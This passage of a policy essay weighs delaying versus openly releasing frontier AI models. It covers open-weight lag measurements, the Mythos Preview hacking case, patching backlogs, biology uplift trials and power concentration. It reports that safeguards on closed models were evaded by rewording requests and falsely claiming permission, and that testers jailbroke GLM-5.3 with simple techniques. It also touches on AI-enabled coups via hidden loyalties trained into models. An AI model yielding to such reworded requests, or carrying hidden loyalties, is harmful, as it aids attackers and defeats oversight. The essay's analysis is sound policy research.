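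The formula also assumes that a month of delay and a month of release are equally easy to correct. A developer can end a delay at any time, but it can't take back published weights. Waiting therefore has a value that the formula omits, because the developer may learn more about m and H while it can still choose. This matters less for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw, though it can't reverse the harm already done.

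In practice m would fall gradually. If a rival's closed model has weak safeguards, it can reduce m before any free model does. Free models may catch up on one task months before another, and the strongest of them need expensive hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year, so an attacker with little money may wait longer than a well-funded one. The lag also depends on other developers' decisions. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai was delaying the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work.

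Finally, the formula adds up harms and benefits that fall on different people. A patient whose hospital has lost its records to an attack and a programmer who has to use a weaker assistant for five months would probably disagree about the values of H and B.

### How far behind the free models are

Unlike the other quantities, the catch-up lag is something people have measured repeatedly. Their results for 2026 run from about two months to ten.

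*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 separate exercises, such as attacking a web application or working out what a compiled program does, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

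AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer network simulations. When a model gets stuck partway through, the testers also can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. Nobody defends the simulated networks, so the test is better evidence of the gap between models than of the danger to a well-run company.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. It found hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6, released in February, and overall ability similar to GPT-5.2, released in December. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, so it lagged by about four months in hacking and six months overall.

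Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models in general ability by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its researchers measure ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, they take the best open-weight model and find the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, so a statistical tie counts as catching up. If they required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag would grow to six months.

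Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of the lag may be too low. Closed developers don't always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. CAISI saw a similar pattern with GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote itself.

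Two other measurements concern hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research estimated open models to be about 5.7 months behind closed ones, using tasks that it rated by how long they take a human. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

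The most recent figures, for general ability, come from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. When the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, it was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a new open model arrives, so a measurement on release day gives a shorter figure than an average over several months. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

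| Measured by | Period in 2026 | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter definition |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, for GLM-5.2 | July | Hacking; general | About 4 months; about 6 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | First half of the year | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | During the year | General | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
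| Barry | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December | General | 3 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 for Ergo |

A developer estimating L should prefer private tests of the specific ability that worries it. Raschka's three-month figure would be a poor choice for a decision about hacking tools. The developer also needs to know how long free models will take to match its unreleased model, but most of these measurements start from models that the public could already use. If the unreleased model is well ahead of those, the lag should be longer.

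### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview is the best available case for checking this reasoning. Anthropic said it was holding the model back so that the organisations in Project Glasswing could scan their own systems and repair the flaws they found before attackers had anything similar. Free models later came close to it on at least one important test.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports more than 10,000 flaws found in critical software. The number of flaws with fixes written and installed would be a better measure of V.

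Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack). The launch publicity had conflated the two. For exploit development, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later in April, was two to three months ahead of the trend. Some sceptics had judged the two models about equal, partly because they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

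The evidence is less clear on whether the model is better than earlier ones at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as good as elite human researchers, although it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attacks to check defences) in under three weeks. But the partners were also spending far more than before, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

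There is some evidence that other AI tools would have found some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. The start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate the model. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, had reportedly already run several AI scanners over their code, and Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this area lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious. That still saves maintainers a lot of work, since somebody has to check every report.

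In the delay model, m was probably high for exploit development and much lower for finding flaws. V is harder to attribute to the restriction, because Anthropic's usage credits would have helped defenders even if everyone had had the model. The restriction itself kept the model from attackers while defenders worked through the results.

The restriction deprived people of less than a simple delay would suggest. Anthropic released Fable 5, with its blocks, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, and from then on most people were missing little. Those still losing out were people whose work the blocks affected, mainly biologists and security professionals outside the list of partners.

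Free models had not caught up by July, when CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in Anthropic's own test on the same flaws, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, counting only complete working attacks. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". The team could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques.

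Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in presenting an unguarded open model as dangerous. But its figures are consistent with other testers' results. Irregular called GLM-5.3's performance the strongest it had recorded for an open-weight model, although the model completed only three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios.

The lead over free models therefore lasted about five months on this test. In June, a forecaster would have had reason to expect about a year, if Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend for closed models and open models trailed that trend by four to seven months. Either Z.ai reproduced the jump unusually fast or ExploitBench overstates its model's ability. On Barry's broader index, GLM-5.3 may not have quite caught up. Counting back six to seven months from his October article gives roughly the date when Anthropic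 announced Mythos Preview, but counting back from GLM-5.3's own release gives an earlier date.

### Whether open models made the restriction moot

In June, before GLM-5.3 existed, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments should stop trying to keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people. His main evidence was a young man in Addis Ababa who had broken into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The man often gave the models only vague instructions, and they researched the targets and wrote the attack code. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. When a model flagged a request, he reworded it and said he had permission.

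Uren thinks the same man could by then have done as well with Qwen 3.6, a free model running on his own computer. He calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", and concludes that governments should improve the security of government and private systems to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk.

The case is good evidence that m is low for ordinary break-ins. It also supports the warning by Kapoor and colleagues about closed models, since both models he used were closed and their safeguards barely slowed him down. But it is weak evidence about Mythos Preview, whose distinctive ability was to build attacks on well-defended software. The best free model was still far behind on that skill when CAISI published its scores two weeks later. Uren was right about the direction of change, but it took until about September for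 the restriction to stop making much difference on ExploitBench.

The reply to Uren is that a temporary advantage can still be worth having. AISI describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders, and Anthropic said from the start that it expected the head start to be short. If m was high for exploit development, the delay prevented harm even though nobody could extend it. The word "moot" overstates the disagreement, because AISI and Uren both want organisations to improve their security now. They disagree about whether withholding the strongest models helps in the meantime.

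That reply justifies a temporary delay, and it gets weaker as free models improve. Security professionals who can't get the unblocked version of Claude can now download GLM-5.3, and so can attackers. Epoch AI rated Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview, so by the autumn the reason for keeping Mythos 5 from ordinary defenders was much weaker than in June. Anthropic has since released stronger versions. Each one requires a new calculation, with new values for m and the lag, and a developer can't assume that it will have five months again.

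## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

If holding a model back delays attackers by only a few months, the outcome depends heavily on what defenders manage to do. According to the resilience argument, defenders everywhere should get early access to the same tools as attackers. Like Uren, its supporters expect dangerous abilities to spread whatever any one developer decides, so they would focus on strengthening society's defences.

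Sayash Kapoor, lead author of the 2024 study of marginal risk, makes this case with Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They call restriction brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, which could fail if one discovery made training much cheaper. Their precedent is the fuzzer, a tool that has long found software flaws at a scale no human can match. Anyone can download one, yet fuzzers became a standard tool of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

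Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues explain in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) why control over access weakens with time. The computing used to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, twenty-nine organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government that wanted to control access to models this capable would have to monitor ever smaller developers.

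Bernardi and colleagues propose that society complement limits on AI models with measures that act later in the chain of events leading to harm. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into opening up its systems. The measures fall into what they call avoidance, defence and remedy. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance) and train staff to recognise such emails (defence). If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted among the real ones make the stolen files less useful (remedy).

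Hardly anyone objects to staff training. The dispute is over whether giving everyone a capable model helps defenders more than attackers, and for that to be true, three conditions have to hold:

1. Defenders actually have access to the model, including for work that looks like an attack.
2. They can act on what they learn, which takes staff, money and permission to change the system.
3. Their fixes reach vulnerable systems before attackers exploit the flaws.

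### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026 AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI later found that its own models had done it during an internal test. Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions to learn what the agents had done.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first sent the intrusion log to leading hosted models, which it doesn't name. The log contained real attack commands, working exploits and traces of the servers that controlled the intrusion. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

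The company then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. AI agents using the model reconstructed the timeline, listed the passwords and keys that the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

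The case is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can hinder a legitimate defender when help is most urgently needed. It also shows that a model some months behind the frontier can be good enough for an important defensive job. Hugging Face advises other organisations to prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

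Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, who saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models let the company work "without asking anyone's permission". His business is built around open models, but his practical point holds regardless.

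Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* observes that the victim in the Hugging Face case had less capable tools than the attacker, because OpenAI had switched off restrictions on its own models for the test. The law firm argues that restricting the defender against such an attacker adds almost no safety and has a real downside. This is true when the attacker is a developer testing its own models, but most attackers are not developers. Providers filter hosted models mainly to stop customers from misusing them, and the case doesn't show how many customers the filters stop. The attack also didn't involve an open-weight model, so it can't be used to estimate the harm that published weights cause.

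Trusted access might have solved the problem without open weights. OpenAI (2026) reported that it brought Hugging Face into its programme after the intrusion, when Hugging Face's staff had already begun containing the damage with open models. A company that enrols in advance should meet fewer refusals, but it still depends on the provider's approval and sends its data outside the company. Running an open model avoids both problems if the company has the hardware and the skill, as Hugging Face did. A small hospital is equally free to download GLM-5.2, but it would probably have nobody who could set it up during an attack.

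### Fixing flaws as fast as AI finds them

The other two conditions concern repairs, and the evidence on those is less encouraging. In May, Anthropic reported that progress in securing software was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than how quickly they could find them.

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software and that it has reported to maintainers. A post on Openwall's security mailing lists (2026) preserves the figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, according to Anthropic (2026). The share known to be patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

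Recent reports lower the patched share because maintainers have had little time to deal with them. It is fairer to count only the flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws in that group, maintainers would have patched at most 39% of the group after more than five months. The true figure may differ slightly because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling Anthropic.

The security expert Bruce Schneier noticed the low patch count in June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called something about the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic's page now includes details of a flaw once its private disclosure period ends, so outsiders can check more of the company's claims over time.

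One reason is that few people are available to write the fixes. In a passage of Anthropic's May report quoted by longform.social, several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly. They were also receiving large numbers of poor bug reports written by AI. Wide access can burden defenders as well as help them, because it lets many more people send reports without adding anyone to deal with them.

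A patch protects only the people who install it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Across about 13,000 organisations, only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as already under attack were fully fixed in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. SecurityWeek adds that the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix than the year before, and CyberScoop quotes Verizon's explanation that there is often "not enough time for patching all of them".

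Verizon collected the data before the surge in AI-assisted flaw hunting, so AI can't explain the decline. The figures also cover flaws that organisations have the strongest reason to fix first. Attackers can learn from the fixes, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed. Software that updates itself, such as a web browser, may come close to meeting the third condition. Many hospitals and small firms probably don't meet it, and a better flaw-finder would mostly add to their list of unfixed flaws.

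### The open letter of July 2026

A week after Hugging Face described the intrusion, a group of technology companies made a broader case for open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), they were responding to the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using such models.

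Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) contains the letter dated 24 July and its 25 original signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the security company CrowdStrike. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X. Google and OpenAI had signed by 27 July. Willison counted 235 signatories on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). A day later, Microsoft's copy of the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

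The signatories argue that open weights create competition among model developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. They expect this to lower costs and keep the gains from AI from being concentrated in a few hands. They also say that open weights let customers keep their own data and avoid dependence on one provider.

The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they oppose prohibition, because attackers use advanced AI and defenders need "models with comparable capabilities". They add that closed models are not inherently safe, since outsiders may be unable to detect a failure in one. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. With open models, many researchers can look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.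 They want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms".

The argument about comparable capabilities is strongest when attackers already have an equally capable model, as they did by late September, when GLM-5.3 was free to download. It is much weaker when a release would give attackers those capabilities for the first time.

The signatories also rely on a comparison with open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. The comparison holds only in part, because programmers can often find and correct a fault by reading source code, but nobody can do this by reading a model's weights.

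The letter asks the US government to fund computing power and shared research tools and to avoid premature restrictions, but it doesn't commit any signatory to publish a model. OpenAI could sign it in July and still keep its strongest models closed.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its closed models from competition. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated one, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The table compares his position with the signatories' main claims. Distillation, a term used in the table, means training one model on the outputs of another.

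| The signatories' claim | Amodei's position |
|---|---|
| Open weights give more people access to AI | Agrees |
| They strengthen competition | Agrees, "at least for some use cases" |
| They give customers more control | Agrees |
| Targeted rules should deal with unlawful distillation | Agrees, and wants a crackdown on industrial-scale operations |
| Governments should not prohibit open weights | Agrees that there should be no blanket ban |
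| Openness helps people develop safeguards | Doubts that it necessarily does |
| Defenders benefit from wide access to capable models | Doubts that they necessarily benefit more than attackers |

On the last two points, Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His wording makes the signatories sound more certain than they were. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and they didn't claim outright that defenders would gain more than attackers. Neither side offered measurements of who would gain more.

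Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He considers it irrelevant whether such models are open, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret. His second worry is misuse, where he says open-weight models potentially carry more risk than closed ones. But he sees no point in banning American businesses from using open-weight models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

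He supports keeping advanced chips from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He concedes that testing would have to be worldwide to work, so China would need to take part.

Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest here, but Amodei rejected the ban that would have protected its business most directly. His proposal also has a gap. The balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on how quickly hospitals install patches, which can't be predicted by testing what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold.

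The two sides differ most over when a restriction is justified. The signatories would wait for demonstrated harm, while Amodei would test for danger first. Waiting may be tolerable for software, where people can often repair the damage and learn from it, but with a contagious disease the first demonstrated harm could be a pandemic.

### Why biology may be different

A software company can write a fix once and send it to millions of machines at almost no cost, though their owners may be slow to install it. A vaccine has to be developed, tested in trials and manufactured, then given to people one at a time. Amodei worries that capable models could let attackers use widely available materials to quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised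 the first vaccine less than a year after scientists identified the virus, but getting it to people took much longer.

His fear depends on how much AI helps an attacker. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to either internet access alone or internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist would make a virus from a known genetic sequence, and had to work out the methods and materials themselves.

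Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also generally got further through the procedures. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Only nine people finished the sequence, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completion. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The models tested are more than a year old, and current ones might help more.

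The results are quite different for tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one test of virology knowledge, their average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. The two studies are compatible because answering a question about a procedure is easier than carrying it out. In the laboratory trial, models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and people with AI requested the correct materials no more often than people without it.

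For now, physical skill seems to hold novices back, which suggests placing defences at the physical steps of an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. These measures work whether an attacker has an open model, a closed one or none. But they would do less against someone who already has a laboratory and training, and the trial of novices did not test how much AI helps such people.

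Rare catastrophes, which the simple delay calculation left out, may matter most in biology. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* gives a personal estimate that open release of models able to help amateurs significantly would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. A 1% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people would give the same average. But the essay also argues that open weights speed up safety research and make the public more aware of AI, and that effects on the risk of a later AI takeover could easily outweigh these deaths. The estimate applies to models more helpful than those in the 2025 trial.

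### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, combines a short delay with the resilience argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was answering a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from malicious people through controls on chips, weights and safeguards.

Toner argues that a government can follow the most advanced models by watching a small number of very expensive computing centres. But keeping a fixed ability from everyone, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, gets harder every year because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

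Toner's alternative is to treat the time between the arrival of a frontier model and its widely available equivalents as an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cybersecurity, she suggests helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building the newest AI abilities into defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biology, she lists DNA screening, broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

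Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying wide release for a limited time, which Toner supports, and researchers can start it sooner by forecasting a dangerous ability earlier. In her view, the buffer for AI that helps novices create known pathogens had already begun when she wrote.

The measured lags of a few months show roughly what defenders can do within a buffer. An organisation that needs 43 days to install a patch has enough time if a patch exists, but most of the flaws that Anthropic reported by May had no known patch by November. A few months is too short to develop vaccines and build the factories to make them. Work on biological defence therefore has to start from a forecast, well before any model has the relevant ability, and cheaper measures such as screening have to cover the years in between.

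Toner admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if several new dangers arrive at once. Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience also requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies and industries, and that the US federal government has a poor record at this. A restriction on a few AI companies needs only an order from the executive branch, so it remains tempting even to officials who expect it to fail within months. Such an order provides no extra staff for schools, small firms and volunteer maintainers, the defenders least able to use a powerful model when it reaches them.

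## Who gains power when access is restricted

Whoever enforces a restriction on access to an AI system gains power over the people it keeps out. They may be able to cut users off, raise their prices or change what the system will do for them. They may be able to keep competitors out of a market, for example through safety rules that only large firms can afford to follow. They may also be able to watch people, coerce them or seize control of a government. Publishing a model's weights weakens some of these powers much more than others.

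The Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that limits on access let a few companies and US agencies decide who may use advanced AI and what answers they get. Users come to depend on systems they can't inspect, and guarding models takes money and attention that could go into repairing software. The Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the federal agency that defends civilian networks. If open models catch up anyway, the public will have given up control without gaining lasting safety.

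The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview and thinks Anthropic probably meant well, but it worries about the precedent. A less scrupulous company could use the same reasoning to control what its users can do, and governments could misuse that reasoning too. The June order that shut down Fable 5 followed a public clash over military use of Claude, so critics suspected that the White House was also punishing Anthropic.

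### Power over users

A company that hosts a closed model can change what customers get without asking them. Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden limits visible because researchers complained, but customers were not entitled to that change.

A company that hosts a model also holds its customers' records. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* gives the example of a New York judge who in January ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations suing it for copyright infringement. The people who had written to ChatGPT weren't parties to the case. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, OpenAI would not have had their conversations to hand over.

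These powers matter less when customers can easily leave. Hrant Kostanyan of the AI company Reflection writes in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) that three providers handle about 88% of the AI requests that large American businesses' software sends in regular use. By contrast, Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) cites a November congressional report that found that 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter passes requests to whichever model a customer chooses and probably attracts customers who like to compare models, so its figure shows that switching is possible, but not that most businesses do it.

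Price and control both give companies reasons to switch to open-weight models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Airbnb told the report's investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility", and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on top of Kimi K2.5. Open weights therefore reduce a provider's power over companies that have engineers.

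### Who can run Kimi K3

It is harder to show that open weights give everyone power. The July open letter, in the copy published by Microsoft (2026), describes open-weight models as ones that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good test of this claim. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and that its overall performance is somewhat behind that of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

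A computer running the model has to keep all those numbers in memory. At 4 bits each, which is already a compressed form, they take up

2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

Moonshot's published files are slightly larger, about 1.56 terabytes, because some of the numbers are stored more precisely. Running the model also takes memory for the text it is processing.

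| Machine | Memory | Can it run Kimi K3? |
|---|---|---|
| One of 2026's new AI laptops, at most | 128 gigabytes | No: it could hold about 9% of the weights |
| A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips | 2.3 terabytes | Yes, though this is about the minimum |
| A cluster of 64 such chips | 18.4 terabytes | Yes, at the scale Moonshot recommends |

Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, according to SemiAnalysis. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. Large companies, governments, well-funded universities and cloud providers can run Kimi K3 themselves, but a household, a small clinic or a local newspaper can't. The laptops in the table can run models of around 120 billion parameters, less than a twentieth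 of Kimi K3's size.

Hosting firms make large open models available to people who can't run them themselves. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can offer a model once its weights are public, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. Competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. If one host bans a customer, raises its price or withdraws an old version, the customer can keep using the same model through another host. Claude and GPT customers don't have that option if the developer closes their account.

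Customers of a hosting firm have less privacy than someone who runs the model alone, and a government can order every host in its territory to stop. Hosts also need chips. Amodei says that open models only partly relieve the concentration of economic power, because people still need computing power to train and run them. He has an interest in saying so, but the arithmetic for Kimi K3 supports his claim. Open weights replace one gatekeeper with dozens of competing ones, which is a real gain for users but falls well short of giving everyone power.

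### Power over markets

David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes regulation to suit itself. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports Sacks's claim that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Sacks argues that start-ups and open-weight developers would then drop out. He compares an AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices that license American drivers, and predicts long queues of models waiting for approval. He considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize".

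Closed developers stand to gain from pressure on open models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* observes. They could gain from the campaign against distillation, for example. Supporters of open models fear that if officials treat distillation as theft, the rules will also apply to models whose developers never copied anyone.

Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, and others apply only to the most capable models. This is a good answer for start-ups but a weaker one for an open-weight developer big enough to compete with Anthropic, because that developer would be above the threshold. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls the threshold a "regulatory cliff".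 Closed developers control how people use their models, so they can more easily comply with licensing and export controls and manage uncertain liability.

Whether the charge of regulatory capture is fair depends on what a rule requires. A test before release costs money, but an open developer can pass it as well as a closed one. But no developer of open weights, however rich or careful, can meet a duty to monitor users or to withdraw a model after a problem. The danger might justify such a duty, but the duty would also remove Anthropic's open-weight competitors at the frontier. Anthropic's motives don't settle whether the charge is fair, since a sincere company and a calculating one could support the same rule.

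Kahn defends regulation by noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they face plenty of rules. The comparison is less reassuring for frontier AI, where the cost of chips has already limited the field to a few firms and losing one competitor would matter far more.

The Manhattan Institute reports that the leading closed developers have also asked Congress for protection from competition law so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. The institute proposes granting this protection only to laboratories that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluations of the risks. This condition would require the firms that benefit from cooperating to create competition for themselves.

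Open release can also build market power. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, says that Meta publishes some models, while keeping its best ones private, to make its closed competitors' products cheap and interchangeable. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees a similar strategy in China's free models, with the money coming from sales of the equipment and services around them. A firm that owns data centres can afford to give away a model if people then rent those data centres to run it.

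### Power over citizens and states

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the most extreme danger, that a few people could use AI to seize a country. People who seize power have always needed many others, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the ministries, and some coups have failed because those helpers refused. The paper argues that AI systems able to do the same jobs would remove this protection, because a leader could make them loyal to one person. A developer or an intruder could also train a hidden loyalty into systems that a whole government then adopts. Finally, a small group might have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, designing weapons or planning.

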